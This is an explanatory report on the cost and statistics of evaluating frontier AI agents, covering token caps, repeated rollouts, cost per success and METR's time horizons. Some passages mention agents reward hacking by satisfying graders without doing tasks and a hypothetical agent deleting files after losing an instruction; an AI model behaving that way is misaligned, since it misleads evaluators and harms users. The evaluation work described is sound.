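Caching makes these prices plausible. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts a 100-million-token rollout at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. That is 85 cents per million tokens, close to the 73 cents in the cached 100-step example on Opus 5. At 85 cents, a rollout that used all 50 million tokens would cost about $42, so an average of $10 suggests that most rollouts ended well before the cap. The price also depends heavily on the model. The same 100 million tokens cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight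 models, although DeepSeek V4-Pro also got less far in the test.

AISI concludes that evaluation is expensive because a reliable estimate of a model's ceiling requires many tasks and several repeats of each. With 71 tasks, five repeats and $10 per rollout, testing one model costs $3,550 and testing ten costs $35,500, nearly as much as HAL's original 21,730 rollouts. Twenty repeats at the same price per rollout would raise the cost for ten models to $142,000.

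AISI acknowledges that its samples were large enough to show the effect of budget but too small to estimate success rates precisely. It also could not determine exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold rather than the model. With the same type of scaffold, the newer models gained more than the older ones, so the model must account for some of the gain. In March, it was still unclear whether the result extended beyond cybersecurity.

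### The same test on other kinds of work

In June 2026, AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues addressed that question in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The models were three generations each of Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5 series, released between May 2025 and March 2026. They also reanalysed AISI's earlier results from two security benchmarks. One was a set of 71 short exercises with a cap of 50 million tokens, and the other was The Last Ones, a single long exercise on a simulated company network with a cap of 100 million.

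All the rollouts in the main experiment used the same scaffold, which compacted the history whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. After submitting an answer, a model could revise it or try another approach, up to 999 times. In one condition, the scaffold only confirmed that it had saved the answer. In the other, it reported whether the answer was right and ended the rollout if the answer was fully correct. To avoid paying for repetition, a judge model stopped a rollout when three answers in a row were essentially the same.

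Each model attempted each of the 398 tasks five times in each condition, for a total of 23,880 rollouts, slightly more than HAL's original total. The table shows how much the average score rose between the token cap that evaluators usually set and the cap in this experiment. Where the usual caps vary, the table uses the highest. The last column gives the average gain per doubling of the cap.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual cap, tokens | Tested cap, tokens | Average gain, points | Gain per doubling, points |
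|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

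The gain on TerminalBench was small mostly because its highest usual cap is already close to the tested one. Per doubling of the budget, it gained nearly as much as FrontierMath. The starting point also matters on SWE-Bench Pro, where published limits range from 50 to 250 steps, which McFadyen and colleagues estimate as between 473,000 and 16 million tokens. Raising the budget beyond 16 million tokens gained almost nothing, but an evaluator using a limit near the lower end would miss much of the improvement. According to AISI's summary of this research, *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

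On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget 625 times the usual one brought almost no improvement. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help when a model can put them to use, for example by running code, testing a partial result or searching for another route. On HealthBench, the model had no tools and could do little to check its advice. They also consider possible flaws in the test setup, such as a scaffold that suits the benchmark badly or a judge model that can't recognise further improvement.

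The agents often left much of their budget unused. On every benchmark except TerminalBench, at least 92% of rollouts without feedback ended because the model kept giving the same answer. On SWE-Bench Pro, only 8% used up their 30 million tokens. The evaluator pays only for the tokens a rollout uses, which limits the cost of setting a high cap. A flat curve may also mean that the model treated a wrong answer as final, and a scaffold that made it test its work more thoroughly might still improve the results.

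The models also had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam, yet scores rose by 12 points. Some of that gain came from extra guesses, because a rollout counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model couldn't identify which one. On most benchmarks, scoring only the first or last answer lowered the results. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points when models were told whether each answer was correct and 8.3 points when they weren't. Automated tests can provide that feedback in software work, but someone who asks a hard chemistry question usually can't. The 12 points are therefore a generous estimate of what a user would gain by paying for more tokens.

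The FrontierMath result is reasonable evidence of a gain on hard mathematics, but the size of the gain is very uncertain because the test used only 12 problems. Each problem is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain of 11.7 points is less than one and a half problems. The gain also varied widely between models, with a spread of 11 points around the average. The problems are public, and newer models may have seen some of them in training. Scores on all five benchmarks aren't comparable with published ones because the tests used larger token budgets and reduced task sets.

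### When a curve has levelled off

McFadyen and colleagues needed a rule for deciding whether a curve was still rising at the cap. They compared the score at the cap with the score at half the cap and converted the difference into a rate:

g = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. The Institute describes growth below 1 point as weak, which corresponds to a gain of less than 0.3 points over the last doubling of tokens.

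By this rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models were still improving on the short security exercises at 50 million. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual cap of 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, most models levelled off between the usual cap and the larger one tested.

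The rule is sensitive. On a benchmark with 100 tasks, each model had 500 rollouts per condition, so two successes in the second half of the budget were enough for a curve to count as rising. "Still rising" can therefore mean that substantial capability remains hidden, or only that a couple of rollouts succeeded late.

A flat curve can also have opposite meanings, so an evaluator has to look at its height as well as its slope. On The Last Ones, the curves of both the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the exercise.

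AISI is now trying to define what it calls minimum informative budgets, the smallest budgets at which a model's reach has stopped growing. McFadyen and colleagues define reach as the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent rollouts, which excludes most lucky successes. If a model failed a task with such a budget, an evaluator could conclude that the task was probably beyond the model, at least with that scaffold.

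An evaluator can only confirm that reach has stopped growing by paying for rollouts beyond that point, and the point may change with the next model. AISI is therefore also developing ways to forecast high-budget results from cheaper rollouts. An obvious starting point is to fit a logarithmic trend to the results up to 10 million tokens and extend it to 50 million. But the forecast will be too high if the results fall below that trend in between, which evaluators can't tell from the cheaper rollouts alone.

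### How the cap changes trends

AISI kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens for its cyber time horizons so that it could track progress with every model facing the same limit. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that it completes at a stated rate, in this case 80%. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported a February estimate that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

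AISI acknowledged that this cap understates what the models can do. It kept the cap so that results would remain comparable over time, and because its tasks had become too easy. Only six took a human expert eight hours or more, and without a cap, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time under the cap, and solved the other every time without it.

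*More compute, more capability* estimates horizons at several budgets, using a statistical method that accounts for rollouts cut off by the cap. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the frontier horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The longest task in the suite was 12 hours in May, so the 14-hour figure probably relies on extrapolation. For one recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, well within the range of the tasks.

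The token cap affects the measured rate of progress as well as the measured level. Among models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A trend that much steeper would shorten a doubling time of 4 months to 2.5 months. Tasks that take people longer also tend to take agents more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. As models become able to do such tasks, the cap hides more of their improvement.

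AISI also reports that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. McFadyen and colleagues found clear support for this on the security exercises, FrontierMath and TerminalBench. Release date made little difference on the other three benchmarks they compared, so a fixed cap may distort trends very little on some kinds of work.

A low cap can also be adequate for ranking models. In its July study, AISI matched the best open-weight models with closed models that performed similarly on its security tasks, using a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When it raised the limit to 50 million and used a larger set of tasks, each open model still matched the same closed ones. An evaluator can therefore often save most of the money by using a low cap to find out which of two models is stronger, but can't rely on the resulting scores to judge whether a model has crossed a danger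 threshold.

Readers often can't allow for a cap because the published results don't state it. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources of results on these benchmarks, including developers' reports and public leaderboards. Of these, 42 did not report a token limit, 57 did not report a spending limit, and 34 did not report how many rollouts each task received.

### Choosing a cap by cost per success

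If success keeps rising with the logarithm of the budget, there is no natural place to stop. Irregular proposed cost per success as a guide. It is the total cost of all rollouts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. Under a cap B, it equals

C(B) / S(B)

where C(B) is the average cost of a rollout and S(B) is the share that succeed. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 rollouts on a set of hard tasks and calculates the results under three caps:

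| Cap per rollout | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success | Cost of each additional success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2 | $99 | $50 | – |
| $5 | 20 | $455 | $23 | $20 |
| $20 | 30 | $1,555 | $52 | $110 |

With the $1 cap, almost every rollout stops before it can succeed, so the evaluator pays for 98 failures to get two successes. At $5, many more rollouts finish. At $20, most of the extra money goes to rollouts that will never succeed. Raising the cap lowers the cost per success as long as each additional success costs less than the current average, and the cost per success is lowest when the two are equal. AISI and Irregular both found that the cost per success on their difficult tasks fell and then rose as the cap increased.

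AISI recommends looking for this minimum as a way to measure capability without overspending. The minimum is useful for estimating what a capability costs to use, but it is a poor guide to a capability ceiling because larger budgets produce further successes at a higher price. In the example, a $5 cap would miss a third of the successes found with a $20 cap. If even one success would be alarming, $110 may be a reasonable price for finding it.

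Kassianik and colleagues gave DeepSeek v4 Flash, an inexpensive open-weight model, three attempts at each of 39 security challenges. It succeeded in 76.1% of attempts with a cap of $0.80 per attempt, and in 86.4% with a cap of $2.10. The total cost rose from $30.43 to $48.88. The cost per successful attempt rose from 34 to 48 cents, but each additional success cost about $1.53. (The paper lists $1.03 and $1.45 because it divides the cost of all three attempts by the number of challenges solved.) The lower cap costs less per success but understates the model's success rate by 10 points.

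The same model gained almost nothing from a larger budget on defensive work, in which it used a company's security records to answer questions about a past incident. Doubling the cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score from 73.0% to 73.9%. Kassianik and colleagues attribute this to the task, which rewards choosing the right searches more than making many of them. A good cap for one set of tasks may therefore be wasteful for another, even with the same model in the same field.

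### Zero Energy: $168 for a median run

AISI's most demanding test to date shows how little a long rollout can cost. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports on a simulated company network that the institute designed to be much harder than The Last Ones. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an infrastructure fault cut short the twelfth (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

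GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. If these medians are close to the averages, the 23 successful runs cost less than $7,000 in total. The test took five months to build, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, so staff time probably cost far more than tokens. A setup error gave the models an easier start than AISI intended, so runs on a corrected version may cost more.

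Under a cap of 50 million tokens, which was high by the standards of March, at least half of the 12 runs would have counted as failures, because the median run used 73.1 million.

Lower prices account for only part of the difference in cost between the two models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists $8 per million input tokens, $0.40 for cached input and $40 for output. Input and output are 20% cheaper than on GPT-6 Astra, and cached input is 60% cheaper. Even if the model had read nearly all of its 73.1 million tokens from the cache, that would have cost only $29 of the $168, so the rest must have gone on output and uncached input. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, the same run would have cost at most about $247, still far below $429, so the newer model must also have used fewer tokens or a cheaper mix of them.

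Twelve runs were enough to answer AISI's question. If a model succeeds in all 12, its true failure rate under those conditions is below 22% with 95% confidence. To bound the failure rate below 1%, AISI would need about 300 successes in a row, which would cost about $50,000 at the median price.

### Saving on repeats

Much of the expense comes from repeats, so AISI has also looked for ways to run fewer of them. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) introduces optstop, a tool that decides during an evaluation whether more repeats are worth the cost. After each batch of results, it estimates the range in which the true score probably lies. It stops repeating a task, or a whole group of tasks, once that range is narrow enough or has stopped changing. Unlike Shi and colleagues' method, which saves money by ending individual rollouts early, optstop lets each rollout finish and cancels later ones.

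Pilditch tested the tool on evaluations planned to run 200 tasks ten times each, or 2,000 rollouts. Across nine settings, the tool removed between 57% and 97% of the planned rollouts and reached the same overall conclusions as the full evaluation. Stopping early is risky when a model almost never succeeds, because the next rollout might be the rare success that matters. The tool therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%.

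The tests used public benchmarks of single questions, such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, and repeated each question ten times, so many of the repeats could be cut. AISI's *Optimal stopping* warns that an evaluation with fewer repeats may save a smaller share of its rollouts. McFadyen and colleagues' experiment used five repeats per task, but at $10 per rollout, cancelling even 100 rollouts saves $1,000.

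## Many short attempts or a few long ones for the same money

Suppose a rollout costs $10 under a cap of 50 million tokens and 40 cents under a cap of 2 million. For $10, an evaluator can run one long attempt or 25 short ones, and the better choice can depend on the aim. If the aim is to find out whether the model can do a task at all, one success is enough, so the evaluator should choose whichever option is more likely to produce one. If the aim is to measure how often the model succeeds with 50 million tokens, 25 short attempts don't measure that, though they may give a precise estimate of how often it succeeds with 2 million.

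### One success for a fixed sum

Let S(b) be the chance that one attempt at a task succeeds within b tokens. If the evaluator splits a total of B tokens equally among k independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − S(B/k))ᵏ

If a long attempt succeeds 30% of the time and a short one 5%, then 25 short attempts produce at least one success 72% of the time, more than twice as often as the single long attempt.

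This assumes that the model has a 5% chance on every short attempt. The 5% might instead be an average over many tasks, where the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others in a short attempt. In that case, 25 short attempts at each task still solve only 5% of the tasks, while one long attempt at each solves 30%. As on τ-bench, only repeated runs of each task can show which case is closer to the truth.

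McFadyen and colleagues had up to ten rollouts per model on each task. They compared one attempt that used the whole token budget with ten attempts that each used a tenth of it, and averaged the results over six models.

| Benchmark | Total budget, tokens | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total budget at which ten short attempts overtake one long one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
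| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

On HealthBench, ten attempts of about 2,300 tokens each already did better than one of 23,000. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten short attempts beat a single long one only once each short attempt reached 2.3 to 3 million tokens.

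The last three benchmarks in the table give the model a working computer, where files and programs persist from one step to the next. To fix a bug, an agent has to find the relevant code and reproduce the fault before it can test a repair. Every new attempt starts on a clean machine, so the agent has to repeat those first steps. If they take a million tokens, ten attempts of a million tokens each all run out before the repair begins, whereas one attempt of 10 million has 9 million left for it. A model can answer an exam question in a few thousand tokens, so it loses little by starting again.

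The HealthBench gain is probably too large. An answer there counted as a success if it scored above 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the grading model was erratic. Its scores differed from the consensus of two stronger judges with a standard deviation of 0.24. One passing grade out of ten is enough for a success, so grades that are too high affect the result more than grades that are too low. The errors therefore don't fully cancel out, although McFadyen and colleagues argue that they do because they go in both directions. On Humanity's Last Exam this problem is negligible, since the judge wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers.

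On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less than older ones from splitting the budget into short attempts. This fits AISI's finding that newer models make better use of a long rollout. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, but with only 12 problems this could be chance.

### When to start again

Many tasks have better and worse answers rather than a single right one. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) worked out how fast an agent must improve on such a task to make continuing worthwhile. They rated solutions with Elo, the system used to rank chess players, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

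Imagine n independent attempts competing against m others of the same kind. Each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the odds that the best one belongs to the first group are n to m. In Elo points, the first group's lead is

400 × log₁₀(n/m)

Making ten times as many attempts therefore gains exactly 400 points on any task. An agent should continue an attempt while using ten times as many tokens would gain more than 400 points, and start a new attempt once it would gain less.

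Liu and colleagues gave four agents up to 100 million tokens per session on 14 problems. Several agents initially improved faster than independent attempts would have, but all four were improving more slowly than that by the largest budgets. Kimi K2.7 reached this point at 38 million tokens on a shape-packing puzzle. A budget of 100 million tokens covers 2.6 sessions of that length, which the study rounds to three. Three sessions beat one long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355, so they would produce the better solution about 82% of the time against the long session and 89% against the short ones.

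Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent commits early to one approach and then has trouble abandoning it. A new session gives it a chance to pick a better one. Their rule is hard to apply, however, because they had to run full-length sessions to find the 38 million figure, and the average curve for similar problems put the change in the wrong place. The rule is most useful to someone who will run the same task many times.

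A similar rule appears in *SEAR* (2026), where agents develop control policies for robots. At a fixed budget, whether splitting it into shorter runs helps depends on how long the model takes to reach its first success. Tripling the budget to allow three full-length runs helped every model. The best of three runs scored 17 points above a single run on one benchmark and 5 points above it on another. The 17-point gain fell to 15 when the best run was chosen by a separate validation score, which is closer to what a user could do.

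Agents can also share their work within an attempt. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, divided a budget of 100 agents into ten separate teams of ten. The best team beat the best of 100 lone agents on 10 of 12 long tasks, and it beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where they compared the two. Teams did better than lone agents on average, and running ten of them still gave ten chances at an unusually good result.

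All these comparisons keep the best attempt, so they need a reliable way to recognise it. Automated tests or a secret string hidden on a target computer can provide one.

### Measuring a success rate

Now suppose the evaluator wants to know S*, the success rate with an ample budget, but runs n rollouts under a lower cap, where the true rate is p. The measured rate p̂ misses S* partly by chance and partly because the cap cuts off some successes:

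p̂ − S* = (p̂ − p) + (p − S*)

Squaring this and averaging over many repetitions of the evaluation removes the cross term, because p̂ equals p on average. What remains is

expected squared error = (S* − p)² + p(1 − p)/n

The first term is the squared shortfall from the cap, and the second is the squared standard error. If each rollout costs c, a total budget of M pays for n = M/c rollouts. A lower cap makes each rollout cheaper, so the same budget pays for more of them and the second term shrinks, but the extra rollouts don't change the first term.

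The table below is an illustration based on AISI's example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. On a logarithmic scale, 10 million is halfway between these budgets, so the table uses a success rate of 17.5% there. The target is the 30% success rate at 50 million tokens, and the typical error is the square root of the expected squared error.

| Cap, tokens | Cost per rollout | True success rate | Typical error with $100 | Typical error with $10,000 |
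|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $0.40 | 5% | 25.0 points (250 rollouts) | 25.0 points (25,000 rollouts) |
| 10 million | $2 | 17.5% | 13.6 points (50 rollouts) | 12.5 points (5,000 rollouts) |
| 50 million | $10 | 30% | 14.5 points (10 rollouts) | 1.4 points (1,000 rollouts) |

With $10,000, long rollouts give a much smaller error than short ones. Even 25,000 short rollouts leave an error of 25 points, because they estimate the rate at the short cap, which differs from the rate the evaluator wants. With $100, the middle cap gives a slightly smaller error than the long one, since ten long rollouts are too few for a precise estimate. The middle and long caps give equal errors at about $116. In this example, the lower caps make sense only for an evaluator who can't afford a dozen long rollouts.

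The example assumes that cost rises in proportion to the cap. But many rollouts finish early and cost the same under either cap, so a lower cap saves less than the table shows. Without compaction, a lower cap can save more than the table shows, because the cost of re-reading grows faster than the number of steps.

Choosing what to measure matters more. If users will only use 2 million tokens on a task, 5% is the right answer and short rollouts measure it best. But even the long rollouts are too short to show the model's highest success rate if success is still rising at 50 million tokens.

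The formula also treats every rollout as a random draw from the tasks that matter. Miller showed that repeating a small set of tasks doesn't reduce the error from the choice of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, add that repeats can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks either. In their example, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on a task that makes up three quarters of the work and 80% of the time on a task that makes up the rest, so its true success rate is 35%. A benchmark that weighted the two tasks equally would give 50%, and that 15-point error would be another fixed term in the formula.

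### When the event is rare

Short rollouts look much better for testing whether a model does something unwanted more than once in 100,000 rollouts. By the rule of three, an evaluator needs about 300,000 rollouts without a failure to rule that out. Those rollouts cost $3 million at $10 each and $120,000 at 40 cents each.

Short rollouts are a cheaper way to find a failure if it occurs as often in them as in long ones. This is plausible for a failure that occurs in the model's first reply, such as giving out private data on request.

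If failures are spread evenly through the tokens, the advantage disappears. A 50-million-token rollout is then about 25 times as likely to contain a failure as a 2-million-token one, and it costs 25 times as much. Either way, $120,000 buys 600 billion tokens in which a failure could occur. The 300,000 short rollouts rule out a failure rate above one per 100,000 stretches of 2 million tokens, but a long rollout contains 25 such stretches, so long rollouts could still fail as often as once in 4,000.

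The worst case for short rollouts is a failure that appears only late. Suppose an agent violates an instruction not to delete files, but only after compaction has dropped that instruction from its history. A rollout that stops before the first compaction can't show this failure, so 300,000 clean short rollouts provide no evidence about it.

Evaluators can't easily tell which case they are in. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines the related question of whether an agent's risk of failing a task rises or falls as it works. Success rates on tasks of different lengths could mean that the risk falls, or that each task has its own constant risk. In the second case, the riskier tasks tend to fail early, so the average risk among the remaining tasks falls even though each task's risk stays the same.

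Repeated runs can distinguish between these explanations. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task. If both succeed more often, the risk rises during the task. Zhao applied this test to public data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. No model showed clear evidence of a falling risk. Five leading models showed signs of a rising risk in the older of two datasets, but tasks whose difficulty doesn't match their length could produce the same result. Evaluators therefore have little reason to assume that the risk is highest early in a rollout.

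### A cheap pass before the long runs

An evaluator doesn't have to use the same cap throughout. One mixed design runs every task under a low cap, saves the state of the failed rollouts, and continues a random sample of them to the high cap. If q is the share of the continued rollouts that succeed, the estimated success rate at the high cap is

S(high) = S(low) + (1 − S(low)) × q

With the illustrative prices, 1,000 short rollouts cost $400 and produce about 50 successes. Continuing 100 of the failures costs another $960. If 26 of them succeed, the estimate is 5% + 95% × 26%, or about 30%, with a standard error of 4.2 points. But the same $1,360 would pay for about 140 rollouts run straight to the high cap, with a standard error of 3.9 points. Starting with short rollouts makes the estimate slightly worse because the $400 goes toward a very precise measurement of their success rate, which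 hardly affects the final estimate.

The design helps when the low cap is enough to determine most outcomes. If the success rate were 60% at the low cap and 70% at the high cap, the same scheme would give a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. Rollouts given the high cap from the start would cost $4.24 each on average, because 60% of them would succeed and stop after using at most 40 cents' worth of tokens. The same $1,360 would buy about 320 of these rollouts, giving a standard error of 2.6 points.

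This estimate works only if the sample is random. An evaluator who continues only the most promising failed attempts will find more successes for the money but will overstate the success rate.

A first pass can also show where repeats are most useful. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, run a few rollouts of every task and then send more of the remaining rollouts to the tasks with the most variable results. The ideal number for each task is proportional to

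√(p(1 − p))

where p is the model's success rate on that task. A task with a 50% success rate should get about 3.6 times as many rollouts as one with a 98% success rate. Since the pilot gives only a rough estimate of p, the method pools information across tasks, and it never assumes that a task with no successes so far has no variation at all.

Shen and colleagues tested this with six models on 1,418 questions. Compared with running every task the same number of times, the method reduced the variance of the average score by 12.8% at 8 rollouts per task and by 33.6% at 64. The larger reduction is equivalent to running 50% more rollouts. The reduction would probably be smaller for evaluators who can afford only five long agent runs per task.

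This allocation is wrong for finding a capability ceiling, because it gives few rollouts to the tasks that the model failed every time in the pilot, which are the ones where a longer attempt could change the result. To choose among them, an evaluator can start with how long each task takes a person. AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent used to solve a task rose in proportion to human time raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1. A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens, though individual tasks vary a lot around this trend.

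Early results also help predict final scores. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models the first 20% of every agent run on a research task and asked them to forecast the final scores. Over 100 tasks, the best model's ranking of remaining improvement had a correlation of 0.72 with the real ranking, compared with 0.54 for the best conventional method. The forecasts improved as the models saw more runs of each task. These tasks had continuous scores, so the early results showed partial progress that a pass-or-fail test would hide.

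*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) proposes that evaluators looking for harmful behaviour concentrate repeats on scenarios where a failure would do serious damage, such as those that involve payments or irreversible actions. The raw share of failures in such a test overstates how often the model fails in ordinary use, so the evaluator has to reweight the results before reporting a failure rate.

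### Forecasting long runs from short ones

If the shortfall from a cap were predictable, an evaluator could correct for it and never pay for the long runs. In the illustrative example, success rises by the same amount from 2 to 10 million tokens as from 10 to 50 million. A forecast for 50 million is therefore

S(50M) ≈ 2 × S(10M) − S(2M)

Rollouts under the 10-million-token cap provide both numbers. In effect, the evaluator counts each success between 2 and 10 million tokens twice, and the second count stands in for a success that would have come later.

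With $100, this forecast has a standard error of 9.6 points, compared with typical errors of 13.6 and 14.5 for the middle and high caps without a forecast. With $10,000, its standard error is 1.0 point, compared with 1.4 for long rollouts. But these figures assume that the trend continues exactly. With $100, the trend can be wrong by about 11 points at 50 million tokens and the forecast will still do as well as ten long rollouts, but with $10,000, an error of slightly more than one point removes its advantage. Extrapolation is therefore most attractive to evaluators with little money, while those with more can afford to measure the rate directly.

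Forecasts for individual rollouts have done poorly in tests. When Zhao and colleagues showed forecasters the first 5% to 20% of a single research run, none did better than assuming the score would never improve again. Agents' scores tend to stay flat for long stretches and then jump, and the models predicted gains that didn't come. Adding the task description and settings increased the error of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two strongest forecasters, by 27%.

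Whether a rollout will pass or fail is easier to predict on some tasks than on others. The method in *Divergent Paths* (2026) stops a rollout once it can predict the outcome with enough confidence. On one test of tool use, it stopped 45% of rollouts early, predicted 84% of those correctly, and saved 20% of the steps. On another, the figures were 37%, 90% and 16%. On AgentClinic, a test with simulated patients, its predictions were close to chance.

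The method of Shi and colleagues also worked less well with unfamiliar scaffolds. On TerminalBench, it saved 25% of steps when the training data contained no runs by the same model, but only 18% when it contained no runs with the same scaffold, with a similar loss of accuracy. Both methods learned from rollouts that had ended under existing limits, so they can predict that an agent will fail under the usual cap, but not whether it would have recovered with five times as many tokens.

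An evaluator who relies on extrapolation can check it with a small number of full-length rollouts. In the example, 100 of them cost $1,000 and give an estimate with a standard error of 4.6 points. That is enough to detect a 10-point error in the extrapolation, but not a three-point error.

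## METR's time horizons: longer tasks and the price of tokens

METR gives its agents large token budgets and checks afterwards whether the budgets were large enough. It bases its time horizons on full-length rollouts rather than forecasts, so its work shows how much staff time and how many tokens that approach takes.

METR reports horizons at success rates of 50% and 80%, based on how long tasks take people. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that it pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks under the same instructions as the agents, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses experts' estimates. The horizon therefore measures how difficult tasks are, not how long agents spend on them. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

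### About 1,000 runs in one to two weeks

METR first connects the model to a scaffold, sometimes a commercial one such as Claude Code or Codex, and uses a small development set of tasks to fix faults that make the agent fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. It then runs the agent six times on each task in a larger, separate set, up to a token and time limit. The total is about 1,000 runs, which implies about 170 tasks.

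The runs should take about a day, but METR has to restart some of them when the infrastructure breaks or a task turns out to be faulty. It then checks whether the agent had enough tokens and whether it cheated by satisfying the grader without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several reviewers decide whether to change the scores. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks. Cheaper tokens would barely shorten it, because most of the delay comes from repairs and reviewing.

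Running each task six times adds only modest precision. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks average 50%, then by Miller's formula six runs per task reduce the standard error by at most 15% compared with one run. But the repeats also show which tasks the agent can do reliably, and they give reviewers more chances to notice a broken task.

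### Why there is no 99% horizon

To find a horizon, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. On a logarithmic time scale, the curve has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 99% gives

t = h × (1/99)^(1/β)

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. If β were 1, its 80% horizon would be a quarter of that, or 34 minutes, and its 99% horizon would be about 83 seconds.

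METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short. Very short tasks are hard to design, as are reliable measurements of how long humans take on them. By the rule of three, a model must solve about 300 different tasks of similar length, with no failures, before an evaluator can rule out a failure rate above 1%. Nearly all of the tasks must also be sound. If grading errors made 2% of them impossible, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. The obstacle is the supply of good tasks, since the tokens for such short tasks would cost very little.

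### Why measurements above 16 hours are unreliable

METR has too few long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but only five of those have measured human times. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could already do most of it.

When a model solves some of the hardest tasks, few failures are left to show where its success rate falls to 50%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives this as the reason the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The estimates also become more sensitive to how the data are analyzed. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularization, a penalty that keeps the fitted curve from becoming too extreme. Correcting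 the mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon results, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Running the same tasks more times wouldn't help much, because the uncertainty comes mainly from the tasks themselves.

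The essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues that METR could easily fix this by adding longer tasks and has the money to do so. Someone who appears to work at METR agreed in a reply that the shortage was a real problem and said the group was working on it. Money for tokens is probably not the main obstacle, since AI companies have given METR access and tokens for its evaluations.

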